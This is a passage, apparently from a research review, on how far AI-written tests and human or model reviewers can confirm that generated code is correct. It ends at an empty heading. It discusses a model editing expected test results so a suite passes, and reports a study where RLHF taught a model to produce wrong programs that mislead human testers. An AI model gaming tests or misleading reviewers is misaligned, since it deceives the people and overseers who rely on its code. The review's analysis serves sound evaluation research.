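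The supplier should also list every later change to the tests. If `fee(12) == 0` failed on the first run and the suite now passes, the museum could check the list to see whether the model corrected the function or changed the expected price. The same record should include how many programs the model wrote before choosing one, since a pass is weaker evidence if the program was the best of a hundred than if it was the only one.

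Some tests could stay out of the revision process. A model might write twenty tests, use fifteen to repair the program, and run the other five once at the end. If 70% of the repaired programs are right, and 95% of the right programs and 50% of the wrong ones pass the last five tests, a pass raises the probability that a program is right from 70% to 82%. If the program fails and the model repairs it again, those five tests are no longer independent of the program, and the supplier needs new ones.

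Kadam found a similar problem with tools that scan code for quality issues. When a model revised its code using a scanner's reports, the scanner counted fewer issues, but a separate model acting as judge rated the revised code lower for every model tested. Kadam recommends evaluating any such technique with measures it doesn't use, and comparing it with generating several programs with the same amount of compute and picking the best.

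Other disclosures bear on whether the premises hold:

- where each expected result came from, such as a sentence in the description, an answer from the user or the program's own output
- whether the test writer had seen the code
- which parts of the program the tests replaced with mocks, and which software versions they ran on
- how the inputs were chosen, and, for a random sample, what it was drawn from and how many cases failed
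- what the model decided about cases the description leaves open, such as `fee(-3)`

A supplier with many customers could also check a random sample of past deliveries thoroughly and publish what share of the programs that passed their own tests were wrong. The recipient then wouldn't have to guess p, a and b, at least for similar programs from the same model. The supplier would have to repeat the check for each new model, because both the programs and the tests change.

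The disclosures are unreliable if the model writes them from memory, since a model that cheats on the tests may also leave that out. The software that runs the tests can instead keep a log that the model can't edit, with the time of each run and a copy of each version of the code and the tests.

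## Experiments on people who judge code and tests

Even if a supplier says how the tests were produced, the recipient still has to decide whether to accept the program. Experiments can measure how often people decide wrongly and whether tests change that rate.

### Measuring false acceptance and false assurance

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong program or rejecting a right one. Each has its own rate:

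false acceptance rate = wrong programs accepted ÷ wrong programs reviewed

false rejection rate = right programs rejected ÷ right programs reviewed

Measuring the effect of tests takes two groups of reviewers, one with the tests and one without:

false assurance = false acceptance rate with tests − false acceptance rate without tests

The result is positive if the tests led reviewers to accept more wrong programs, and negative if the tests helped reviewers catch them. The researcher has to assign tests to reviews at random, because otherwise a difference could have another cause, such as suppliers attaching tests mainly to easy programs.

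The false rejection rate matters because tests might simply make reviewers say yes more often. Here are three invented results.

| Reviewers | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 40% | 80% |
| With tests that make them more willing to accept | 55% | 95% |
| With tests that help them tell right from wrong | 20% | 90% |

In the second row, false assurance is 15 percentage points. The reviewers are no better at telling right programs from wrong ones, since the gap between the columns is still 40 points, but they might be better off overall. Out of 1,000 programs, of which 900 are right, they accept 15 more wrong ones and reject 135 fewer right ones. That is a good trade if accepting a wrong program does less than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This may be true for a program that calculates a ticket price, but it is surely false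 for one that calculates the load on a bridge.

Some studies ask people how much they trust a model instead of counting how often they accept or reject its code. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 papers on trust in language models among software engineers and found that researchers define trust loosely and measure it inconsistently. Acceptance and rejection are easier to define, and they determine whether faulty code gets used.

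### Approving tests before choosing a program

Fakhoury and colleagues tried out TiCoder on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. There were three short Python tasks:

- check whether a string consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore
- find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0
- find the largest product of neighbouring numbers that keep increasing

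Each task came with four wrong programs written by GPT-3.5 and the benchmark's correct solution. The programmers had 15 minutes to say which program was right, or that none was. They could run the programs but not edit them.

Each programmer did all three tasks, with a different assistant each time. The first assistant showed all five programs at once. The second started with two generated tests, asked whether each should pass, and removed any program that conflicted with the answers. The third showed only the tests' inputs, asked the programmer to supply the outputs, and removed any program that produced different outputs.

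| | No tests | Approve or reject each test | Supply each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct judgements | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Self-reported workload, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Confidence, out of 20 | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Approving or rejecting tests more than doubled the share of correct judgements (p = 0.001). The improvement from supplying outputs was not statistically significant. Both ways of using tests significantly reduced workload, by about 16 or 17 points. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance, but answering questions about tests did not appear to slow people down overall.

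The samples are very small. The published averages are consistent with 6 correct judgements out of 15 without tests, 11 out of 13 with approval, and 11 out of 17 with supplied outputs. Programmers were meant to use each assistant equally often, so the unequal totals suggest that something went slightly wrong. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the main comparison. This is weaker evidence than the reported 0.001, which comes from a model that also allows for differences between people and tasks.

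Part of the improvement may have come from having fewer programs to choose from. After two correct answers, a programmer saw only three or four of the original five. Suppose people without tests pick the right program 40% of the time and each of the four wrong ones 15% of the time. If one wrong program is removed and its share is divided among the rest in proportion to their own shares, people pick the right one 47% of the time, or 57% if two are removed. On this rough calculation, having fewer programs explains much, but not all, of the rise to 84%.

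The tests were also unusually informative, because the researchers made sure that they caught one or two of the five programs. In ordinary use, TiCoder ranks tests by how evenly they divide the programs. It counts how many pass and how many fail, then divides the smaller number by the larger. Among the museum's four programs, `fee(12) == 0` passes on two and fails on two, so its score is 1. `fee(5) == 0` passes on three and scores 1/3, and `fee(30) == 10` passes on all four and scores 0. When a single program arrives with a suite it already passes, every test in that suite scores 0. A reviewer can still learn something by reading these tests, but they cannot eliminate the program.

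The programmers didn't always know what the output should be. One test for the missing-number task used the list 1, 2, 4, 6, for which the correct output is 0. Everyone who saw that output approved it. Of those who had to supply it, half wrote 0 and half wrote 3, apparently because the second group overlooked that the count starts at 0. After a wrong answer, the third assistant removed the correct program, so the best remaining choice was to say that no program was right.

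Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might also have approved the test if its expected output had been 3. The dangerous case in a delivered package would be a test like that, which enforces a fault with a plausible wrong number. There is some evidence that people would reject a wrong test. In the underscore task, one generated test wrongly required the function to accept "Hello_world", which has a capital letter. Everyone who had to approve or reject that test rejected it, although one of the five people who had to supply the output gave the same wrong answer.

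In a separate simulation, the researchers used each benchmark's official solution to answer TiCoder's questions as a perfect user would. With GPT-4-32k on MBPP, one question raised pass@1 from 67.1% to 81.6% when the simulated user only approved or rejected the test, and to 84.8% when it also corrected wrong outputs. In the experiment with people, however, participants did worse when they supplied outputs than when they simply approved or rejected tests, though not significantly so. Supplying outputs gives TiCoder more information, but people make mistakes when they do it.

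Tests also seem to have helped people understand the task. Programmers without tests struggled to ask what "increasing contiguous subsequence" meant until they had made up an example, while those with tests could point to one. Tests delivered with a finished program could help in the same way, provided their expected results are right.

The single score for correct judgements does not distinguish between kinds of mistakes. At least five of the nine failures without tests were false acceptances, in which people chose a wrong program. But every task included a right program, and the assistants never presented just one program to accept or reject. The experiment therefore shows that answering questions about well-chosen tests can help people find a right program among several, but it does not measure false assurance.

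### Judging whether an assertion is right

TiCoder depends on people recognising wrong expected results. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability directly with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers.

The assertions were postconditions, statements about the output that should be true for every valid input. For the museum's function, one might write:

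```python
assert (result == 0) == (age <= 12)
```

This requires free admission up to age 12 and a nonzero price above that age. It is correct but incomplete, because a function that charges adults 20 would satisfy it.

The experiment used 26 short functions from HumanEval. Each had one correct and one incorrect postcondition, which GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. A postcondition was incorrect if it would fail on at least one correct output. The researchers prepared five versions of each postcondition, for a total of 260 combinations: one with no comment, and four with comments that were accurate, too strict, incomplete, or both too strict and incomplete.

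Each programmer judged ten postconditions, each shown with the function, its description and any comment. They had to assume that the function was correct. They said whether the postcondition was right and how completely it described the function's behaviour, and rated their confidence in both answers.

They accepted 73.9% of the correct postconditions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. This is only slightly better than accepting a fixed share at random. If 90% of a model's postconditions were correct, this kind of review would reduce the share of incorrect ones among those accepted only from 10% to about 7%, and it would discard a quarter of the correct ones.

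Programmers' confidence averaged around 4 out of 5 whether the postcondition was right or wrong, and whether their judgement of it was right or wrong. Time was somewhat more informative, since programmers who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who missed it. Experience with programming, assertions or language models didn't predict accuracy.

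The biggest difference was on a function called `common`, which returns the sorted elements that two lists share, without duplicates. Its incorrect postcondition kept duplicates from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the postcondition requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed that it was wrong, while 92% accepted the correct one. The pattern was reversed on `match_parens`, a function about brackets, where 82% caught the incorrect postcondition but only 18% recognised the correct one. People can fail to recognise correct assertions as well as accept incorrect ones, so a study that counted only false acceptances would miss part of the problem.

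The researchers had predicted that explanatory comments would improve accuracy, but even exact comments made no significant difference. Comments that left something out were worse than exact ones, with about 0.58 times the odds of a correct judgement (p = 0.037). They also raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. The evidence for the drop in accuracy is fairly weak, because the researchers compared several kinds of comment without correcting for that. The lack of any overall benefit matters more to a supplier planning to make tests easier to check by adding a model's explanation of each one.

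Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging postconditions for five of the functions. They used five strategies:

- comparing each part of the postcondition with a part of the function or its description
- following the logic of the postcondition from beginning to end
- trying an example that should pass
- looking for an example that would fail
- going by intuition

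In 31 of the 50 responses, programmers read the English text to form an expectation and then checked the code against it. They often used failing examples, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. That may be why they accept a plausible assertion, since nothing prompts them to look for a counterexample. Programmers relied partly on intuition in 12 responses, and 7 of those were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. With ten participants, these results are suggestive at best, and talking through each step may have made them more careful.

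The results may be too pessimistic for ordinary unit tests. A postcondition covers every input, while a unit test such as `fee(12) == 0` gives one price for one age. In an exploratory analysis, the programmers had about twice the odds of judging an assertion correctly if it contained an arithmetic equality. They also had some sense of how thorough the correct postconditions were, although the correlation between their ratings and a mutation-based measure was only 0.18. On the other hand, a real suite may have hundreds of tests and cover code much longer than these functions. The programmers could also take the function as correct and check the assertion against it, whereas somebody who receives a new program with its tests can't assume that either is correct.

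### Testers who start from generated tests

*Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments on correcting a whole suite of assertions, a different task from judging one. The experiments took place before language models could write usable tests. A total of 97 people, mostly computer science students, had an hour to test a Java class containing five planted faults. Some wrote all their tests by hand, while others started with a suite from EvoSuite, the search-based test generator.

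EvoSuite writes assertions that match what the code currently does. For the museum's function, it would write `fee(12) == 10`, and the tester would have to notice the mistake and change the 10 to a 0. The participants had documentation of the intended behaviour and were told to edit the generated tests so that they failed wherever the class was wrong.

The table gives averages per person, with the figure for EvoSuite users first and for manual testers second.

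| Class | Branch coverage | Faults found, out of 5 | Tests that fail on the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option, first experiment | 85% / 21% | 0.38 / 0.89 | 8.5 / 1.2 |
| Rational, first experiment | 87% / 83% | 2.29 / 2.60 | 5.1 / 2.8 |
| DocType, first experiment | 15% / 24% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 2.5 / 0.8 |
| Option, second experiment | 82% / 19% | 0.33 / 0.58 | 10.5 / 1.6 |
| Rational, second experiment | 83% / 82% | 1.92 / 1.17 | 5.1 / 9.5 |
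| DocType, second experiment | 81% / 27% | 0.83 / 1.00 | 3.2 / 2.1 |
| ArrayIntList, second experiment | 79% / 50% | 0.75 / 0.08 | 2.5 / 1.8 |

Testers often reached far higher coverage with EvoSuite, but the number of faults they found did not differ significantly for any class. In the first experiment, the inputs in the generated suites could have exposed an average of 2.6 to 3.0 faults per class if the testers had corrected every wrong assertion. For the class Option, they found about a tenth of the faults that a typical generated suite could have exposed.

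The last column shows how many wrong tests were left at the end. In the first experiment this number stayed about the same throughout the hour, so people were generally not correcting the wrong expected results. In the second experiment, some EvoSuite users reduced the number, and manual testers also wrote many wrong tests, especially for Rational. Only Option had significantly more wrong assertions with the generated tests both times.

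The low coverage for DocType in the first experiment was due to a configuration error that prevented EvoSuite from loading part of the library. As a result, EvoSuite wrote tests expecting an error that didn't occur when participants ran them. None of the participants pointed this out. They deleted some of the tests but rarely abandoned the suite, and spent much of the hour trying to use it.

Fraser and colleagues describe this as a tendency to stay close to the starting point. For Rational in the first experiment, people with generated tests spent 20 to 30 minutes understanding them before they began testing in earnest. Those who wrote more of their own tests found more faults (a correlation of 0.72), and those who kept more generated tests unchanged found fewer (−0.50). These correlations come from only a few people and don't establish causation.

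The participants were looking for faults and knew they had to check the generated assertions. A recipient who sees only that all the tests passed has less reason to check the assertions, so the experiment may underestimate how many wrong tests go uncorrected in practice. It doesn't measure false assurance, because the participants didn't have to accept or reject the class.

*Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), a study with language models, points in a similar direction. It compared general AI assistance with TestCompass, a tutor that recommends what to test but doesn't write the tests. Among 18 novice programmers, those with general assistance produced larger suites with generally higher coverage and rated their tools as more helpful. Those with TestCompass spent longer on their tests and were more likely to run them and inspect the results. Neither group consistently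 reported gains in knowledge or confidence. People may inspect tests less when a model has written them, so high coverage could come with less human checking, but 18 novices are too few to establish that.

### Reviewers who run the code

Reviewers can also judge a program by running it, and they may do this more if it takes less effort. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an editor that shows the values of a program's variables next to each line and updates them as the user edits. Eight people used this editor. Another nine had to press a button to run the code and add print statements to see intermediate values.

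Both groups chose among the same five AI-written programs for each of two tasks. The first task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, taking the alphabetically first pair in a tie, and none of the five programs was right. The second was to compute statistics from a table of data about dogs, and two of the five were right.

The three people who accepted a wrong program on the letter task all worked without the live display. One hadn't run the code at all. The other two had tried only one program on the supplied input and hadn't noticed that two pairs were tied. One of these two had relied on a comment that wrongly said the program resolved ties alphabetically. Most people with the live display spotted the tie in the intermediate values.

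On the data task, three people, again all without the display, ran out of time before they could decide which programs were right. A trial should record this outcome separately, because it is undesirable but is neither a false acceptance nor a false rejection.

The paper concludes that the live display can reduce both problems. On each task, however, three of the nine people without the display failed and none of the eight with it did, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.206). One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine people without the display failed at least once. An exact test on that count gives a p-value of about 0.03, but it combines two different kinds of failure and nobody planned it in advance. It is still plausible that people check more when checking is easy. On the data task, those without the display spent about 30% of their time in the panel that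 listed the programs, compared with 14% for those with it (p = 0.02).

Running a program helps only if the reviewer picks inputs on which it fails. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed how training can undermine this. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers first watched how people evaluate programs, and found that they write an average of 2.4 simple tests. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. (No human gave feedback during this training. The tests stood in for human judgement, and they matched it almost as well as one person's judgement matched another's.)

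Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They earned more for confident correct answers.

The training made the programs more convincing but hardly any more correct. The students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points. On problems where both versions of the model were wrong, the false acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes when judging programs written after the training, so the rise was widespread within the group. With so few students, however, the rise is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

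The students put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs as the original model's. They spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. In the cases Wen and colleagues examined closely, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests a student wrote, whereas wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students had to rely more on testing.

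In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's passed 58.3%. But the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote, and the original model's often failed the first one. A student who relied on a few simple tests would therefore prefer the worse program.

The students wrote these tests themselves and had no reason to copy the program's mistakes. Their tests still failed to catch those mistakes, because training had favoured programs that pass tests of that kind. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing all the benchmark's tests, its wrong programs misled people far less often. The model was small and is now old, and developers of current models use more thorough rewards. But a supplier that selects programs by simple tests could unintentionally cause the same problem, and a reviewer who adds a few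 more simple tests may not notice it.

### The trial that is still needed

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned whether a wrong program comes with passing tests written by a model. That comparison is needed to measure false assurance.

Such a trial should use mistakes that a model actually made, along with the tests it delivered. A single misreading of the description might have produced both the program and its tests, and planted faults, though convenient, don't reproduce this. The researchers would collect both correct and incorrect programs that pass their own tests. They would check each program against hidden tests and have people compare it with the description, because hidden tests can be wrong too. They should leave out programs that count as wrong only because the description was ambiguous.

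Each program would then appear in three versions:

1. the description and the program
2. the same, with a message that all the tests passed
3. the same, with the message and the tests themselves

A computer would assign the versions at random, and no reviewer would see the same program twice. If reviewers accept more wrong programs with the second version than with the first, the message alone is reassuring them. The difference between the second and third versions would show whether reading the tests offsets that effect.

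The researchers should also sort the suites by the kind of test they contain, because a benefit from one kind could hide harm from another if the trial mixed them together. A fault-enforcing test contains the wrong answer, so a reviewer can see it. A suite of weak tests, such as `fee(5) == 0` and `fee(30) == 10`, contains no wrong answer, so it would probably reassure reviewers more than it helps them. A careful reviewer might still notice that the suite doesn't test age 12.

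Reviewers would accept or reject each program and say how confident they are. The researchers would record both error rates, the time taken, and whether the reviewer opened, ran or changed any tests. The share of wrong programs also matters. About half the assertions in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues were wrong, and reviewers who expect that many mistakes may be much more suspicious than people whose coding assistant is usually right. Running part of the trial with only one wrong program in ten would test this.

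The trial would have to be much larger than most of the experiments so far. If reviewers accept 30% of wrong programs without tests and 40% with them, the researchers would need about 350 judgements of wrong programs for each version, or 1,050 for all three, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An equal number of judgements of correct programs would bring the total to 2,100, which is ten programs each for 210 people. The real number needed would be higher, because judgements by the same person or about the same program are not independent. If only one program in ten were wrong, the trial would need 10,500 judgements to include as many of wrong programs.

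Experiments should also include reviewers who couldn't have written the program. Every experiment described here used programmers or programming students, not people like the museum's manager, who knows the prices but can't read the code. An experiment could compare showing such people the tests as a plain table of ages and prices with showing them only a message that everything passed. Their results might differ from programmers' in either direction. Because they can't catch a mistake by reading the code, they have more to gain from a readable test, but also less evidence to weigh against a reassuring message.

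## Weaker models as testers and judges of code

A language model can also review the code. Model reviewers use little enough compute to check every program, especially if they are smaller than the model that wrote the code. But a smaller model is usually worse at programming, so it helps only if checking a program is easier than writing one.

### Three ways to review a program

A model that only reads the code would compare `age < 12` in the museum's function with the words "up to and including age 12". It can find the fault without choosing an input and notice problems that ordinary unit tests miss, such as a security hole. However, it has to predict what the code does, and may predict wrongly.

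A model that writes and runs its own tests doesn't have to predict what the code does, but to catch the fault it must test age 12 and expect a price of 0. If it tests only ages 5 and 30, or expects a price of 10 at age 12, the faulty function passes.

A model that reads the code along with the test results can check whether the price returned by `fee(12)`, 10, matches the description. It could catch the fault even if the test wrongly expected 10 and passed, and it could overrule a failure caused by a bad test. But it might wrongly accept the program simply because the tests passed.

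### Judging by reading alone

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions. Each model received the description and the code, and hidden tests determined which programs were correct. The researchers first removed 59 problems whose official solution failed the problem's tests, and 27 whose tests accepted an empty or dummy function.

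The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 72% of the correct Java methods and 50% of the wrong ones. In Python it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones. The smallest judge, with 1.3 billion parameters, barely distinguished correct Java methods from wrong ones, accepting 82% of the former and 79% of the latter.

The researchers also examined 15 wrong acceptances and 15 wrong rejections from each judge. In 37% of the wrong acceptances, the judge overlooked faulty behaviour, such as a missing check that the description explicitly required. In 32% it lacked information about other code that the function needed to use, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. The most common cause of wrong rejections, at 33%, was hallucination, in which the judge criticised statements that weren't in the code or reported that something was missing when it was there. Misunderstanding the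 code caused another 19%.

A model's verdict could also change when the code's behaviour did not. The team took 332 correct programs that both GPT models had accepted and rewrote each one without changing what it did, for instance by renaming a variable. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java programs and 36% of the Python ones, though some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs. When the team planted a small fault in each program, each model rejected at least 88% of the faulty versions. Planted faults therefore seem much easier to spot than the mistakes models make themselves, since GPT-4-turbo missed half of those in Java.

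The judges showed little favouritism towards their own code. Crupi and colleagues conclude that judges underrate code written by people, but all the human solutions in the study passed their tests, so a judge could only err by underrating them.

A newer study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), found that models reject too much of the code they review. It gave five models a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 tasks. The shortest prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table compares the shortest and longest prompts on HumanEval.

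| Reviewer | Wrong programs accepted, short / long prompt | Right programs rejected, short / long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% / 0% | 26.2% / 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% / 0.6% | 26.2% / 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% / 5.5% | 25.6% / 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 6.7% / 4.9% | 35.9% / 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 17.1% / 6.1% | 57.3% / 84.1% |

The long prompt made every reviewer stricter, and GPT-4o went from rejecting about a quarter of the correct programs to rejecting nearly three quarters. But asking for an explanation without a correction slightly reduced wrong rejections by Gemini and Mistral on HumanEval.

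The reviewers likely did worse because a request for corrections suggests to the model that something needs correcting. The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't influence the verdict, and these results don't show that careful thought makes reviewers worse. A model that reasons before it answers might do better.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. Nearly half (48.2%) alleged faulty logic, often without an example to demonstrate the fault. Another 14.1% cited a requirement that didn't exist, and 13.2% claimed a mistake at a boundary. For example, a reviewer might reject a correct `age <= 12` and insist on `age < 12`.

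Running the code reduced these false alarms. When a reviewer rejected a program and proposed a correction, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed, they usually changed the verdict to accept. Averaged over the five reviewers, the share of correct HumanEval programs rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the share of faulty ones accepted rose only from 3.7% to 4.6%. But correct programs pass the benchmark's tests by design, so this procedure used information that a reviewer of new code wouldn't have.

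### How CURE rewards a test

Researchers can train a model specifically to write tests. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The difficulty is deciding what to reward.

Yinjie Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, use a method called CURE to train one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. A matrix records which programs pass which tests, with extra columns for tests already known to be correct. A program counts as right if it passes all the known-correct tests, and its reward is the number of those tests it passes.

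The reward for a generated test depends on how it treats right and wrong programs:

- if every right program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it
- if any right program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it

Two of the museum's four programs are right and the other two are wrong, including one that always charges 10. The rewards for the four programs are as follows.

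| Test | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | CURE's reward | Reward for right programs passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fee(12) == 0` | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| `fee(5) == 0` | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| `fee(30) == 10` | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 1 |
| `fee(12) == 10` | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | −2 | 0 |
| `fee(12) > fee(11)` | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | −1 | 0 |

The last column shows a simpler reward, which gives a test 1 point if all the right programs pass it. Under that rule, `fee(30) == 10` gets the same reward as `fee(12) == 0`. Since easy tests are the least likely to be wrong, the model learns to produce trivial ones. When Wang and colleagues used the simpler reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the incorrect ones. With CURE's reward, the figures were 36.5% and 9.1%.

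CURE's reward comes from a calculation about choosing the program that passes the most tests. Let p be the share of tests that are correct, and let θ1 and θ0 be, as in B4, the chances that a wrong program passes a correct test and an incorrect one. Then

μ = p(1 − θ1) − (1 − p)θ0

is the average number of tests by which a right program leads a wrong one, per test run. If μ is positive, the chance that the right program scores higher approaches 100% as the number of tests grows. For the museum's five tests, μ = 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0, so more tests like these wouldn't help. The proof assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, so it doesn't rule out shared misreadings.

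CURE improved the models' tests far more than their programs. Across five benchmarks, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models' share of correct tests rose by an average of 37.8 percentage points, while the share of problems they solved with one program rose by 5.3 points. When they chose among 16 programs using 16 of their own tests, the share of problems solved rose by 9.0 points.

### Adversarial training and training on examples

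*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) introduces UTRL, which trains two models against each other. One writes a set of tests from the task description, and the other writes programs. A test is valid if an official solution passes it. The test writer's main reward is the share of generated programs that fail at least one valid test, so catching four programs out of six gives a reward of 0.67. The program writer's reward is the share of valid tests that its program passes. As the programs improve, the test writer has to find subtler faults.

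The test writer also earns a reward for the share of its tests that are valid. UTRL sets a minimum number of tests so that the writer can't get the full reward by delivering one easy test. With a minimum of ten, a single valid test earns 0.1 instead of 1.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, this way. Using its tests to choose among programs for programming-contest problems improved accuracy 3.1 times as much as using the untrained model's tests. Its tests were also better than those of GPT-4.1 and those of the same model trained on correct tests. The program writer did about as well as one trained directly on the official tests.

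*ATGen* (2025) describes a similar contest in which GPT-4o-mini supplies the faulty programs. The paper argues for such contests because a fixed collection of faults puts a ceiling on how difficult a test writer's tests can become.

UTGen trains its test writer on a fixed collection of examples. To build the collection, Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, start with correct programs and have a model put a fault in each. The model then proposes inputs, and the researchers keep those for which the two versions give different outputs. The correct program's output becomes the expected result, and the model adds an explanation of why that output is right. The test writer learns to imitate these examples when given a description and a faulty program.

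The team tested it on 170 programs with subtle faults, each of which passed between 50% and 95% of the official tests.

| Test writer | Input exposes the fault | Expected result is right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, description only | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, told to make the program fail | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after UTGen | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, told to make the program fail | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
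| Qwen2.5 32B after UTGen | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o, told to make the program fail | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% |

Telling the 7-billion-parameter model to make the program fail improved its choice of inputs, but it got the expected results wrong more often. UTGen improved both the inputs and the expected results. Still, only about a third of the best model's tests exposed the fault with a correct expected result. About 41% had a wrong expected result, and such a test would normally fail a correct program too. One failing test from such a model is therefore weak grounds for rejecting a program.

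Prasad and colleagues reduce these errors by having the model work out each expected result eight times and keeping an answer only if it gets more than half the votes. In an experiment on repairing faulty programs, the 7-billion-parameter model fixed 37.5% of them with this vote and 26.2% without it.

All of these methods need a trusted source of right answers to train a test writer. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, notes that UTRL needs correct programs, while CURE does not but relies on correct tests. UTGen also takes its expected results from correct programs.

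### Small testers for larger programmers

The most direct evidence that a weaker model can help check a stronger one comes from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*. They trained CodeRM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes unit tests, and used it to choose among 100 programs from each of four models. They chose the program that passed the most of the 100 test suites CodeRM-8B generated. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval+.

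| Model that wrote the programs | One program | Chosen with tests from Llama 3.1 70B | Chosen with tests from CodeRM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 78.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.8% | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.0% | 85.5% | 86.4% |

CodeRM-8B's tests did about as well as those of a model nearly nine times its size, and using them to choose among a 70-billion-parameter model's programs improved results by 5 points. The gains on HumanEval+ were smaller for models that solved more problems on their own. Three of the four models gained less on LiveCodeBench than on HumanEval+, with Llama 3 70B rising only from 25.3% to 27.7%. GPT-4o-mini gained slightly more on LiveCodeBench, rising from 34.8% to 39.2%. In a separate experiment on HumanEval+, Ma and colleagues found that adding tests helped more on harder problems.

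Ma and colleagues trained CodeRM-8B on tests written by a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, so much of its skill came from that model. They kept tests that the official solution passed and wrong programs failed. CodeRM-8B is given one of the candidate programs when it writes a test, so it may copy that program's mistakes.

Writing more test suites partly made up for their lower quality. Gemma 2 27B was much worse than Llama 3.1 70B when each wrote one test suite per problem, but about as good when each wrote 100. In one combination of models, however, accuracy fell as the number of programs grew, probably because a larger pool is more likely to include a wrong program that happens to pass the tests.

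A small model isn't always weak. Wang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model trained with CURE to write tests for code from two GPT models, and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| Model that wrote the programs | One program | Best of 16 by its own tests | Best of 16 by the 4B model's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3% | 48.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.2% | 64.4% | 66.2% |

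The 4-billion-parameter tester, which reasons at length before answering, solved 64.9% of the same problems with a single program, more than either of the GPT models it helped. The result therefore shows that a small, specialised model can be a good tester, but it provides little evidence about testers that are worse at programming than the model that wrote the code.

Running tests also worked better than reading code in comparisons between small models. Prasad and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B write ten programs per HumanEval+ problem. Choosing among them with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored programs by reading them raised accuracy from 81.6% to 83.5%, while choosing with UTGen's tests raised it to 88.0%. Ma and colleagues found that using another 8-billion-parameter model to choose among GPT-4o-mini's MBPP+ programs by reading them lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 69.0%.

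### Combining tests with a judge

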